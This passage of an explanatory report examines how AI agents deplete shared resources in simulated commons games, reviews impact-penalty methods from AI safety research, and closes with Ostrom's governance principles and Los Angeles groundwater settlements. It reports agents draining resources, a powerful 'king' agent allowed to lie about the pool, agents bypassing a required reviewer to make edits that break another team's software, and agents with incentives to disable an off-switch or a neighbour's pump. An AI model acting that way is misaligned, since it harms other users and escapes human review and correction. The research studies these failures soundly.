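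Five agents could each take 10 tons a month indefinitely, which would give each of them 120 tons after a year. Of the 13 models in the main results, eight failed to last the year in any run, and seven of those eight averaged less than 21 units per agent because they emptied the resource almost at once. GPT-4o did best, lasting the year in 53 percent of its runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 47 percent. When one of five GPT-4o agents was a newcomer instructed to maximize its own profit, the share of runs that lasted the year fell from 53 to 33 percent.

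Many of these models seem not to have accounted for how their harvests would affect the resource. In a separate test without group discussion, no model chose a sustainable amount more than 30 percent of the time. Piatti and colleagues then told each agent, in a sentence added to its memory, that the resource would shrink the next month if everyone took more than a certain amount. With this information, groups survived four months longer on average.

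Piatti and colleagues call this "universalization", after the moral question of what would happen if everybody did the same. But the sentence also includes the sustainable limit, which may explain much of its effect. *Reproducibility Study* (Silverio, Chezan and colleagues, 2026) found that explicit numerical guidance consistently worked better in GovSim than abstract ethical prompts.

More recent models manage the fishery better when there are plenty of fish. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a harsher version of the fishery. Each of the five agents starves unless it gets seven units a round from its catch or savings, so together they need 35. The fishery lasted all twelve rounds in 72.5 percent of runs when the lake could supply 50 units a round, and in 20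 percent when the sustainable catch shrank to 28.

Rehm's middle case is the most telling. The sustainable catch shrinks to 32.5, but the early surplus is just large enough to cover the later shortage if the agents save it. Only 5 percent of groups got through without anyone starving, and the fishery itself again lasted in only 20 percent of runs. (These agents could talk but couldn't make binding rules.)

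### Draining a shared energy reserve

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues asked when agents begin to take too much, and whether purely selfish agents would have done the same. In the experiment described earlier, four copies of a model each managed one user's electricity and shared a reserve, without communicating. They tested Grok-4.3, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-flash-lite. Each run lasted 24 rounds of one day and one night, but the prompt didn't include the number of rounds.

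Each user has 7.25 kilowatt-hours to spare from the day and needs 10 at night, so the four users together are 11 short. The shared reserve holds up to 60 and starts half full. Each day it regains

renewal = r × stock × (1 − stock / capacity)

Renewal is zero when the reserve is empty or full, and largest when it is half full. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues varied *r* so that the demand of 11 kilowatt-hours was 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2 times peak renewal. They ran each model ten times at each setting. In a further test, they raised demand to 16.2 kilowatt-hours and made renewal faster, so the ratio stayed at 1.2.

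Their main measure, the reserve gap, is the average fraction by which the reserve ends the night below its half-full level. A gap of zero means it never fell below that level, and a gap of 0.5 means it averaged roughly a quarter full. The last three columns of the table show the gaps they calculated for selfish optimizers with different discount factors.

| Demand relative to peak renewal | GPT | Gemini | Grok | Selfish, γ = 0.90 | Selfish, γ = 0.92 | Selfish, γ = 0.95 |
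|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 | 0.356 | 0.042 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 | 0.582 | 0.326 | 0 |
| 1.2, faster renewal | 0.630 | 0.630 | 0.717 | 0.193 | 0.003 | 0 |

All three models preserved the reserve while demand stayed within peak renewal. This is weak evidence of restraint, because an agent can't request more than it still needs, and drawing 11 kilowatt-hours a night doesn't deplete a reserve that regains at least 11. The result does show that the prompt alone doesn't make the agents drain the reserve.

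Once demand exceeded peak renewal, all three models drew the reserve down. At 1.2 times peak renewal, the reserve became practically empty in 29 of the 30 runs, on average in round 14 for Grok, 17 for Gemini and 20 for GPT. The GPT agents' requests averaged only 4 percent more than peak renewal over the first twelve rounds, but a small excess grows because renewal shrinks along with the stock. At this setting, a half-full reserve regains about 9.2 kilowatt-hours a day, while one with 10 kilowatt-hours left regains about 5.

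As a result, more than 93 percent of the expensive grid power these agents needed came in the second half of the run.

Users could have prevented this with a small cut in use. At 1.2, demand exceeds peak renewal by 1.83 kilowatt-hours a night, which is less than half a kilowatt-hour per user, and each user could switch off up to 3 kilowatt-hours. Once the reserve is empty, it regains nothing unless somebody contributes, and each user is short by 2.75 kilowatt-hours every night, six times the excess per user.

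### Selfish or impatient?

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated two benchmarks to find out whether selfishness explains the depletion. Both use the penalties described earlier for buying grid power and switching off demand, and both assume simple policies in which a user always contributes, switches off and requests the same fractions.

The first benchmark is a social planner, who picks one policy for all four users to minimize their combined penalties. In the second, called open access, each user picks the policy that is best for itself, given what the other three do. The calculation stops when it can't find a policy change that would help any one user much if the others kept theirs.

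The reserve survives under both benchmarks when the discount factor is 0.95. With a factor of 0.90, the planner still preserves it in all four main settings, but the selfish users drain it at 1.1 and 1.2, about as far as Grok did. GPT's gaps match a factor between 0.91 and 0.92. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that the agents behaved like impatient optimizers.

In this calculation, users deplete the reserve only when they are both selfish and impatient. Selfish users who care enough about their own later service leave it in good condition, and so does a planner who is as impatient as the users who deplete it. This differs from the usual account of the commons, in which each user takes too much because others bear most of the harm. A designer could in principle prevent the depletion by correcting either the selfishness or the impatience.

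Making irrigation agents more patient would probably achieve less than the energy experiment suggests. In the four-farm example, farms with a 5 percent discount rate, which is also a factor of about 0.95, still drained the aquifer to its floor because each counted only its own bills. One reason for the difference is that an aquifer's recharge doesn't shrink as the stock falls. A farm that helps empty the aquifer faces higher pumping costs but still gets the recharge, while a user who helps empty the energy reserve loses its renewal as well.

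Some of the results don't fit the impatience explanation well. With faster renewal, the models' gaps were more than three times as large as those of selfish optimizers with a factor of 0.90, so no factor in the calculated range explains all the results. Asking for more reasoning effort at 1.2 cut Gemini's gap from 0.455 to 0.102, which suggests that Gemini had mostly failed to work out the consequences. The same change had no clear effect on GPT or Grok. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that limited planning, a poor understanding of renewal or a failure to coordinate could each produce the same pattern.

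The agents may also have expected the game to end soon. A discount factor can represent the probability that the game continues for another round. A discount factor of 0.95 implies an expected length of about 20 rounds, and 0.90 implies about 10. A selfish agent that expected only 10 rounds would have had good reason to use up the reserve.

### One agent with more power

Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, tells the agents how many rounds remain, so uncertainty about when the game ends can't explain their behavior. Four agents share a pool of $120 for twelve rounds. Whatever they leave doubles after each round, up to $120. An agent's payoff in a round is a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what everyone leaves.

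When the agents had equal powers, five of the six models in the main results kept the pool going in every run. The temptation to take from the pool is weak in this game, because an agent that takes $30 earns 10 points but loses 7.5 from its share of the remainder, for a net gain of 2.5.

Borah then made one agent a "king", who acted last and could take everything the others left. GPT-4o still kept the pool going in all five runs and o3 did so in two, but GPT-5 and the other three models never did. Across all eleven models, the survival rate with a king was 73 percent lower than among equals. It was 35 percent lower when the powerful agent acted last but had the same limit as everyone else, and 87 percent lower when the king could also lie about the size of the pool.

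A selfish king earns more by preserving the pool than by emptying it early. Suppose the other three agents take $15 each. If the king also takes $15, it earns 20 points and the pool refills completely, so it earns 240 points over twelve such rounds. If it takes the remaining $75 in the first round, it earns 25 points and the game ends. In the successful runs that Borah illustrates, the kings took little until the last round and then took a large share.

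GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable amount on every question of a written test, but when it played the king, it emptied the pool within a round or two. A farm with the deepest well over an aquifer has a similar but weaker power, because it can keep pumping after its neighbours' wells run dry.

### Hundreds of agents

Four users is also a small number for a commons. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reached groups of 256 in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* by having three models write strategies as code, which can play without further model calls. The prompts asked for strategies that served either the group or the individual user. In each of the resource game's 20 rounds, every player takes either a restrained share or double that amount.

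Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tend to copy the model and attitude that earn others more. On a scale from 0 percent for the worst possible total payoff to 100 percent for the best, the population ended at 91 percent when users played in groups of four and 15 percent when they played in groups of 64. At the end, 81 percent of users in the larger groups had selfish strategies, compared with 44 percent in the smaller ones.

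This is partly because one greedy player affects the stock less in a larger group. If everyone else is restrained and the stock is full, one greedy player among four lowers the next round's stock by 16 percent. Among 64 players, it lowers the stock by less than 1 percent, so its own later harvests hardly suffer. The same effect made forty farms over a larger aquifer behave almost as if they never looked ahead. Small groups also help because some will happen to contain only restrained players, whose visible success encourages others to imitate them.

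Asking for concern for the group wasn't always enough. When all 64 players used Gemini's group-minded strategies, they reached only about 50 percent on the same scale. Claude's and GPT's group-minded strategies did well at every group size.

The imitation results depend on how strongly users copy others who do better, and real users may keep a familiar product even if a neighbour's earns more. However, larger groups did worse under the other settings Willis and colleagues tried.

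### How close are the games to real deployments?

Most of the recent experiments use smaller models, partly because thousands of decisions by a large model are expensive. Stronger models might do better, as they did in the original GovSim. But GPT-5 failed as king where the older GPT-4o succeeded, so capability alone doesn't reliably predict success.

The agents in a group are usually copies of one model. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, argue that copies acting without communication tend to reason to the same choice, which is a problem when they need to divide something. In GovSim without conversation, agents that tried to predict one another gained 207 units in total, while agents that used their assigned roles and the shared situation to work out a division gained 400. Some of the overuse in these games may therefore come from poor coordination rather than greed.

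Groups that mix different models can behave differently from groups of identical copies. In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) combined DeepSeek-V3 with the weaker GPT-4o-mini and found that the stronger model could lead the weaker one to show more restraint. But their agents talked every month, which irrigation controllers on neighbouring farms normally don't do. Farms in the same valley may also run identical copies if one company sells most of the controllers there.

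Prompt wording also affects the results. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) added statements to GovSim prompts about how the agents regard one another. Positive statements generally led to more sustainable harvests than negative ones, and even describing every relationship as neutral gave different results from leaving the statements out.

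In *Framing the commons*, Ghadjari, Saidi and colleagues (2026) had six agents discuss a 15-year policy for a river basin. The group chose the looser policy in seven of eight discussions. In one of these, the moderator raised the tragedy of the commons, and several agents replied that water trading would discourage overuse. The agents chose tighter limits only when the prompt cast them as landowners with a long-term attachment to the basin. Landowners with short-term aims chose the looser policy, so the time horizon in the role seems to have mattered more than ownership. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from eight runs and one family of models.

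Survival rates from these games therefore can't be used to forecast what will happen to a real aquifer. The energy agents saw the exact level of the reserve and how much it would regain, while farmers and their software have to estimate both, which should make real depletion harder to avoid. But real users also have water rights, contracts and courts, and an owner can override a controller that runs up the electricity bill, which should make depletion easier to avoid. Some versions of these games add voting, punishment or sanctions, but these were deliberately left out of the energy experiment.

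Irrigation controllers also learn differently from most of these agents. The wheat agent described earlier trained on a single simulated field with no other pumps. Perolat and colleagues' agents eventually changed their behaviour because they kept learning while the shared apples ran out. A controller that finishes training before installation would not adjust in this way.

Willis and colleagues cite one case from outside the laboratory, though it involves crowding a shared resource rather than depleting it. Crawlers competing to download training data for language models sent so much traffic to small code-hosting websites that some went down.

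## Can an impact penalty protect a resource that many agents share?

A designer can try to stop an agent from emptying a shared resource by changing the agent's reward. An agent tends to deplete whatever its reward omits. An impact penalty lowers the agent's reward for any change it makes to its environment, so the designer doesn't have to list everything worth protecting. Researchers developed the idea for single agents in small simulated environments, and it has new problems when many agents draw on the same resource.

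### Reward minus a penalty

In the general form, the agent receives at each step

total reward = task reward − β × d(actual state, baseline state)

The baseline state is how the world would look in some imagined course of events, *d* measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and β is the weight of the penalty. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) explains the weight with two examples. A robot crossing a room can walk around a vase and lose only a little time, so a small penalty is enough to save the vase. But a robot can't make an omelette without breaking eggs, so a ban on irreversible actions would stop it from making one. Under a penalty, the reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs.

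The designer still has to choose a measure of deviation. Krakovna and colleagues' own measure, relative reachability, counts the options that the agent has lost. In a predictable world, the reachability of state *y* from state *x* is

R(x; y) = γ^N

where *N* is the number of steps the agent needs to get from *x* to *y*, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. A state that the agent can never reach scores 0. The measure is the average loss over all possible states *s*:

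d = average over s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(actual; s), 0)

One test of the relative reachability penalty used a gridworld, a simulated room in which the agent moves one square at a time. A box blocked the way to the goal. If the agent took the shortest route, it pushed the box into a corner, where it stayed permanently. A slightly longer route let the agent push the box aside. An agent with no penalty took the shortest route. So did an agent that received the maximum penalty for any move it couldn't exactly undo, because both routes involved such a move. The agent with the relative reachability penalty took the longer route because a box in a corner makes more states unreachable.

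Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure goals instead of states. Under their method, attainable utility preservation, the designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions that need have nothing to do with the task. For each of these, Q_i(s, a) is the most reward the agent could collect after taking action *a* in state *s*. The penalty adds up how much the action changes these amounts compared with doing nothing, written ∅:

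penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

new reward = task reward − λ × penalty(s, a) / Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

The division keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards, and λ has the same role as β. Turner and colleagues drew the auxiliary rewards at random, and five were enough to keep the agent from pushing the box into the corner. When λ was above 1, however, the agent never finished its task. Reaching the goal ended the game and eliminated every auxiliary reward, so the penalty for finishing was larger than the reward.

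This penalty also applies to gains in what the agent can achieve, because disabling its own off-switch lets an agent achieve more, and a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage that.

The third approach pays the agent for what it could still do afterwards. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, add a bonus:

bonus = β × D × Σ F(i) × V_i(actual)

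F(i) is the probability that the next task will be task *i*, and V_i is how well the agent could do it from the present state. *D* is 1 once the current task has ended and 1 − γ before that. In a gridworld restaurant where a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi to a customer, the simplest version led the agent to take the dish off the belt in every game, because eaten sushi is no use for future tasks. To fix this, Krakovna and colleagues compared the agent with a baseline, an imaginary agent that had done nothing since the start. In a predictable world, each task then counts for the smaller of V_i(actual) and V_i(baseline), so tasks that would have become impossible anyway drop out. With this change, the agent left the sushi alone and still avoided damage in the other gridworlds.

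All three measures look at what the agent itself will be able to do. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, count what other agents will be able to do. When the agent finishes its task, it receives

α₁ × own reward + γ × α₂ × Σ P(V) × V(final state)

Each V gives the future reward that another agent could expect from the state the first agent leaves behind, and P(V) is the probability that this V is the right one. The numbers α₁ and α₂ are "caring coefficients". To penalize harm without rewarding help, the designer can replace V(final state) with the smaller of V(final state) and V(starting state).

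In one test, two agents working at the same time both needed the only key to a factory. For that case, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues gave the first agent a fraction of the second one's reward as it came in. With a fraction of zero, the first agent left with the key, and the two scored −24 and −123. Once the fraction exceeded about 0.011, the first agent returned the key, and their combined score rose from −147 to −58. Such a small fraction was enough because returning the key lowered the first agent's own score by one point and raised the second's by 90.

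### Compared with what?

The simplest baseline is the starting state, meaning the world as it was when the agent began. This baseline works when only the agent changes the world, but in the sushi restaurant other things change it too. When Krakovna and colleagues used the baseline there, the agent took the dish off the belt under both relative reachability and attainable utility.

With an inaction baseline, the penalty compares the current world with the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But suppose the agent's task is to rescue a vase that is about to fall off a conveyor belt. The vase breaks in the baseline, so an intact vase counts as an impact. With most versions of the penalty, the agent rescued the vase, collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

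The stepwise inaction baseline, which Turner and colleagues introduced, is the state that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent is then penalized once for each change, and it gains nothing by putting the vase back. However, this baseline can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole at the time of the comparison, and by the time it breaks, the break is part of the baseline. The usual fix is to simulate what happens with and without the action some way into the future and compare the results there.

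Even that simulation can fail. In the future-task paper, Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. Unless the agent shuts the door behind it, the wind will knock over a vase. Under the simulation, the agent incurs the penalty for the vase when it opens the door. Shutting the door doesn't remove the penalty, so the agent has no reason to do it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend going back to a comparison with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, consider neither version satisfactory, because an agent should undo its effects in some cases, such as the open door, but not in others, such as the rescued vase.

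Doing nothing can also be dangerous. If a self-driving car does nothing on a winding road, it crashes, so a penalty measured against that baseline doesn't count harm that the crash would have done anyway. An irrigation controller has a similar problem if "nothing" means leaving the valves as they are. A pump that is already running would keep running in the baseline, so the agent would receive no penalty for leaving it on.

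### Beyond gridworlds

These methods have not been applied far beyond simple simulated environments. The exact form of relative reachability compares every pair of states, which is impractical in anything larger than a gridworld. In a box-pushing puzzle, calculating the future-task bonus exactly ran out of memory, but estimating it with a neural network reduced side effects from three per game to about one. Later work applied attainable utility preservation to SafeLife, a more complicated simulated environment, where Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues report that a single auxiliary reward worked well. But Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, still judged impact measures to be limited to relatively simple environments, mainly because they require the agent to observe the state of the world.

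Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted Turner and colleagues' penalty to language-model agents. Several evaluators supply the auxiliary scores, and a rule raises the penalty's weight after each harmful outcome and lowers it after safe ones until the rate of harm meets a chosen target. This rule depends on detecting harm promptly, which is seldom possible with an aquifer.

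Computation is less of an obstacle for groundwater, because a designer can penalize changes in the water level directly instead of using a general impact measure. This only requires monitoring wells that can measure the level. The remaining difficulties come from the other users of the aquifer.

### One agent among several

Suppose the agents on the four farms are all rewarded for yield, so each pumps 10 units a year and the water reaches the floor in 24 years, as before. If one agent did nothing, the other three would still lower the water by 1.25 metres a year and reach the floor in 48 years. The table shows that agent's impact on the water level, in metres, under each baseline.

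| Baseline | After 1 year | After 24 years | After 48 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 2.5 | 60 | 60 |
| Inaction since the start | 1.25 | 30 | 0 |
| Stepwise inaction (latest year only) | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0 |

The starting-state baseline penalizes the agent for its neighbours' pumping as well as its own. As in the sushi restaurant example, the agent then has a reason to interfere, perhaps by disabling a neighbour's pump.

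If the penalty compares the aquifer's condition with what it would have been if the agent had never acted, it initially penalizes the agent only for its own contribution. After 48 years the penalty is zero, because the water would have reached the floor by then without the agent, even though its pumping made this happen 24 years sooner. A penalty applied every year would still restrain the agent for decades, but one based only on the aquifer's final condition wouldn't restrain it at all.

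The filter in the future-task bonus has the same gap. A future task might require water no deeper than 60 metres in year 40. The other three farms alone would have lowered it to 70 metres by then, so the filter removes the task from the bonus. The result is the same for each of the four agents, so none loses reward for making the task impossible. If all four had limited their pumping to the rate of recharge, the water would still be at 20 metres.

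The stepwise baseline does best here. Until the water reaches the floor, the penalty covers the same 1.25 metres every year, so it works like a price on each unit of water. A well-chosen weight could bring the penalty per unit close to the shadow price. But the designer would have to penalize only losses. Turner and colleagues' version also penalizes gains, so it would penalize a farm for channelling floodwater into the aquifer.

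### Small losses and slow ones

An agent penalized for every trivial change could hardly act, so a designer may ignore impacts below some threshold. If four hundred farms share an aquifer a hundred times the size, and each pumps 9 units because it considers only this year's profit, each farm lowers the water by just over 1 centimetre in the first year. Together, even after recharge, they lower it by 2 metres. A threshold of 2 centimetres per farm would exempt all of them from the penalty.

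Removing the threshold helps only if the penalty counts the harm to everyone. A penalty on the agent's own future options leaves out harm to the other 399 wells, so the agent would behave like the patient but selfish farms, which still reached the floor.

The harm also arrives slowly. In their gridworlds, Turner and colleagues' planning agents simulated nine steps ahead, a long horizon in a game of 20 steps, with a discount factor of 0.996 per step. If each step were a day of irrigation, a reward one year away would count for only 23 percent of its value. In the four-farm example, at a discount rate of 5 percent a year, only about 5 percent of the shadow price comes from costs in the first year, and about 36 percent from the first nine years. A penalty that counts most of the harm therefore needs a horizon of decades and an aquifer model that is reliable for that long.

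### When the harm is the task

A farm can't irrigate from a well without taking water out of the ground. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) calls side effects like this unavoidable, and gives the example of a car that splashes pedestrians when every road to its destination has puddles. Some methods make the agent stop working when a side effect is unavoidable, which would leave a farm without a crop.

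Lindner and colleagues describe a similar conflict at a chemical plant, where an agent earns a reward for production and pays a penalty for the mass of waste it releases. If the penalty is heavy, the agent shuts the plant down. If it is light, the agent runs the plant but may choose a process that produces a little mostly toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless waste. The same problem could happen on a farm if the penalty depended only on the amount of water pumped, since pumping near a stream or a neighbour's shallow well does more harm than pumping the same amount elsewhere.

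The range of useful weights can also be very narrow. A designer who starts with a high weight and lowers it in steps may go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that does damage. This is probably less of a danger in irrigation, where pumping falls gradually as the penalty rises because of diminishing returns.

Saisubramanian and colleagues also describe a method that ranks the two goals instead of weighing them. The agent first works out the best result it could get on its task, then reduces side effects as far as it can without giving up more than a fixed share of that result. In the four-farm example, an agent allowed to give up 10 percent of the crop's value could cut its pumping from 10 units to about 6.8. To reach the 5 units that recharge supplies, it would have to give up 25 percent, which few owners would agree to unless their neighbours did the same.

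### Charging the group and dividing the bill

The inaction baseline makes each agent's penalty too small because it removes only that agent's pumping from the comparison. A joint baseline assumes that all the agents had behaved differently, for instance by limiting their total pumping to the rate of recharge. With that baseline, the group's impact in the table's example would be 60 metres after both 24 and 48 years. Choosing a joint baseline requires a judgement about how much water should remain. Limiting pumping to recharge would keep the water at a depth of 20 metres, while the social planner would let it sink to 50.

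Someone also has to divide the group's penalty among its members. In 2020, Saisubramanian and colleagues listed how to identify the responsible agent as an open problem. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) offers a solution for robots that can do harm together but not alone. For example, one robot carrying a large shelf down a warehouse corridor causes no trouble, but several at once block the way for workers.

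The method has four steps:

1. Each robot plans its own task without regard to the others.
2. A central monitor calculates the joint penalty P for all the plans together.
3. If P exceeds a set tolerance, the monitor divides it into individual penalties.
4. Each robot plans again with its own penalty included, still putting its task first.

Because the tolerance applies to the group's total, small impacts can't each slip under it. To divide the penalty, the monitor finds P_i, the lowest joint penalty that robot *i* could have brought about by changing only what it controls. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the formulas are

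b_i = ½ × (P_max + P − P_i)

penalty for robot i = P × b_i / (sum of all the b's)

where P_max is the largest joint penalty possible.

In the four-farm example, the joint penalty is the year's overdraft. Three farms pump 10 units each and a careful one pumps 5, so the overdraft is 15, against a maximum of 20. If a heavy pumper stopped, the overdraft would fall by 10, and if the careful farm stopped, it would fall by 5. This gives b values of 15 for each heavy pumper and 12.5 for the careful farm, and penalties of about 3.9 and 3.3. The careful farm's penalty is only a sixth smaller than the others', even though it pumps half as much and takes no more than its share of recharge. The P_max term makes the difference this small. Without it, the penalties would be about 4.3 and 2.1, in proportion to what each farm pumps.

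Fixing the penalty formula is easier than setting up the monitoring and enforcement it requires. The monitor needs data on how much each agent takes and how much harm their combined use causes. Meters would provide the usage data in Kansas, but most farm pumps in Punjab have none. Enforcement is also harder on farms than among Rustagi and Saisubramanian's robots, which belong to one cooperative system, because farms have separate owners who could switch the penalty off. Metering every well and penalizing every agent for its share of the harm would be close to imposing an outside rule.

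### Auxiliary goals that stand for the neighbours

The designer can also choose the auxiliary goals deliberately. If one of them is a neighbour's ability to keep pumping at today's cost, the agent loses reward when it raises the neighbour's bill. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues' considerate reward accounts for effects on other agents directly, and the designer can give each agent a separate coefficient.

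The coefficient would have to be much larger for an aquifer than for the factory key. In the four-farm example, a unit left in the ground saves the other three farms about 1.9 in total over the long run, while the key saved its second user 90 for one point of effort. To leave as much water as the social planner would, the agent needs a coefficient of 1 for every neighbour. Too large a coefficient causes other problems. In one gridworld, an agent with a coefficient of 10 for a neighbour's garden gave up 50 points of reward to build a fence around it, which forced a third agent to take a longer path.

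Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues leave open how to find out what other agents value, and note that different agents may measure their rewards on different scales. Their method also assumes that the other agents follow fixed policies. But farmers pump slightly more when the water is shallower, so the neighbours would use up part of the water one farm saved. If the other three farms maximize each year's profit, they would take about 1.9 percent of the remaining saved water each year, and half of the original amount within about 37 years. An agent that treats its neighbours' pumping as fixed will overestimate how long the water it saves will last.

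### A harm penalty in teams of language models

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) tested a penalty on harm to third parties, using pairs of language-model agents. The agents in each pair had separate programming tasks in a shared codebase. One needed a change to a file the other owned, and the rules required the change to go through a reviewer, who had stopped answering. The owner often made the change anyway, as a favour. In this test the obvious change always broke an absent team's software, although a more careful change would have worked just as well.

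Without a penalty, the owner did a favour on 77.5 percent of the tasks, and 43.9 percent of those favours harmed the absent team. When the agents lost points for harm, favours fell to 70.5 percent of tasks, and the share that were harmful fell to 24.1 percent. Harmful favours therefore fell from about 34 percent of all tasks to 17 percent.

The penalty prevented some harmless help. In one task, an owner without the penalty safely extended how long a single service kept its logs, while an owner under the penalty approved the same proposal but never made the change. In other tasks, the penalty led to better work. An owner who would have raised a size limit for every team instead created a separate limit for the one team that needed it.

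Choudhury and colleagues also tried giving the agents information without a penalty. After each round, an automatic check showed them which edits had broken the absent team's software. The share of favours that were harmful fell to 20.7 percent, but favours rose to 87 percent of tasks, so about 18 percent of tasks ended in a harmful favour, nearly the same as under the penalty. The agents under the penalty also got repeated feedback about harm, so the penalty itself may explain only part of their improvement.

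All these figures come from 20 runs per condition with one model, GPT-6-Luna. The tasks were also easier than managing an aquifer. Every task had a harmless solution, whereas a farm that has already cut its waste can only protect the aquifer further by growing less or changing its crop. The researchers could prove that an edit had caused the damage by reversing it and rerunning the tests, but nobody can reverse a year's pumping to check its effect.

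## Which rules have kept people from emptying a shared resource?

Charging every user of an aquifer for a share of the harm requires an organization that can measure pumping and make people pay. Users of pastures, forests and irrigation canals have run similar organizations for centuries, some with little government help.

### Eight features of rules that lasted

Ostrom (1990), in *Governing the Commons*, asked whether people could save a shared resource by limiting their own use of it. Many scholars once believed that only government control or private ownership could do this. Ostrom's colleagues at Indiana University had gathered references to nearly 1,000 case studies, a number that later approached 5,000. From these, her group selected studies based on long fieldwork that described the resource, its users, their rules and the results.

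The long-lasting cases in the book are mountain pastures and forests in Switzerland and Japan, and irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines. Their rules differ a great deal, even between Spanish systems that lie close together, so Ostrom looked for more general features that they share. She found seven, plus an eighth in the larger systems:

1. Clear boundaries settle who may use the resource and where it ends, so a user who holds back has less reason to fear that an outsider will take what he leaves.
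2. Limits on use suit local conditions, and people who take more contribute more to upkeep, so few feel that they are paying for someone else's water.
3. Most users can take part in changing the rules, so they can drop one that is easy to evade or expensive to follow.
4. The monitors are users or answer to users, so a guard who does the job badly can lose it.
5. A first offence brings a small penalty and repeated offences bring larger ones, which deters habitual cheats without embittering someone who slipped once.
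6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply, so an argument over what a rule means is less likely to end with people ignoring it.
7. The government accepts the users' right to make rules, so a user who dislikes one can't simply ask an official to overturn it.
8. In large systems, small groups manage local matters within bigger organizations that manage the whole, so a group has less chance to pass its problems downstream.

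In the lasting cases, the rules often made monitoring easy or profitable. Theorists had expected users not to monitor one another, because the person who monitors does the work while everyone benefits. Where farmers take turns at a canal, the next in line waits nearby and notices if the current one runs over time. Spanish water guards kept part of the fines, and Japanese village detectives kept the sake they collected from offenders. A user who monitors also learns whether others are complying, which he needs to know before he can safely comply himself.

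Ostrom called her list speculative and didn't claim every principle was necessary. She also wrote that these cases show that lasting self-government is feasible, but not that it is likely.

### How pumpers near Los Angeles divided their water

Ostrom knew how one set of rules began because she had studied the groundwater basins under Los Angeles for her doctorate. Until the 1940s, California law encouraged pumpers there to race one another for water. Landowners had a right to share the water under their land, while cities and water companies that served other land could take only the surplus. But anyone who openly took more than the surplus for five years gained a right that outranked both. Nobody had measured the surplus, so lawyers advised their clients to pump what they needed and defend it in court later.

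The Raymond Basin lies inland, under Pasadena and its neighbours. Pasadena pumped as much as the other 30 producers combined. In 1937, after failing to negotiate a voluntary cut, it sued them. The court asked a state agency to survey the basin. In a 1943 draft report, which cost about $53,000, the agency found that users were taking 29,400 acre-feet a year from a basin that could supply only 21,900, so they would have to cut their pumping by about a quarter.

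Ostrom uses rounded figures to explain the bargaining that followed. In her example, landowners pump 12,000 acre-feet, cities and companies pump 18,000, and the total has to fall to 22,000. A judge who favoured the cities might leave the landowners only 4,000, and one who favoured the landowners might leave the cities only 10,000. If everyone instead took the same percentage cut, the landowners would keep 8,800 and the cities 13,200. Neither side could predict the ruling, and both could lose much more at trial than by sharing the cut.

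Within six months, all but two of the 32 parties had agreed to share the cut in proportion to their pumping. The court approved the agreement in December 1944, giving each producer a fixed share that it could lease or sell. A state agency became the "watermaster", which monitors everyone's pumping.

West Basin, on the coast, was harder. The lawsuit there named about 500 parties, and seawater was already entering the wells nearest the shore. Many inland producers considered this a local problem until a survey in 1944 showed that the sea threatened the whole basin. A later survey put the sustainable supply at 30,000 acre-feet a year, but by 1952 users were pumping 90,000. Even supporters of a cut refused to give up two thirds of their water.

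Their engineers thought that a cut of 25 to 30 percent would do no serious harm. The producers' association drafted an agreement that would take effect only once the holders of 80 percent of the estimated rights had signed, so that no one would have to cut back while most competitors did not. The agreement reached that threshold in 1954. The final judgment of 1961 allowed 64,065 acre-feet a year, still more than twice the sustainable supply.

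Additional water had to cover the rest. In 1959 voters created a district that taxes pumping and spends the money on refilling West Basin and its neighbour, Central Basin. Wells along the coast inject fresh water to keep out seawater. Los Angeles could buy water from northern California and the Colorado River, which limits what western Kansas can learn from its example. In 1985 this imported water cost $240 an acre-foot wholesale, compared with about $134 for pumping groundwater.

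Later groups of well owners could copy the earlier ones. In Central Basin, which had about 750 well owners, the court approved a 20 percent cut in pumping ten months after the suit began. The litigation cost about $450,000, compared with $3 million in West Basin.

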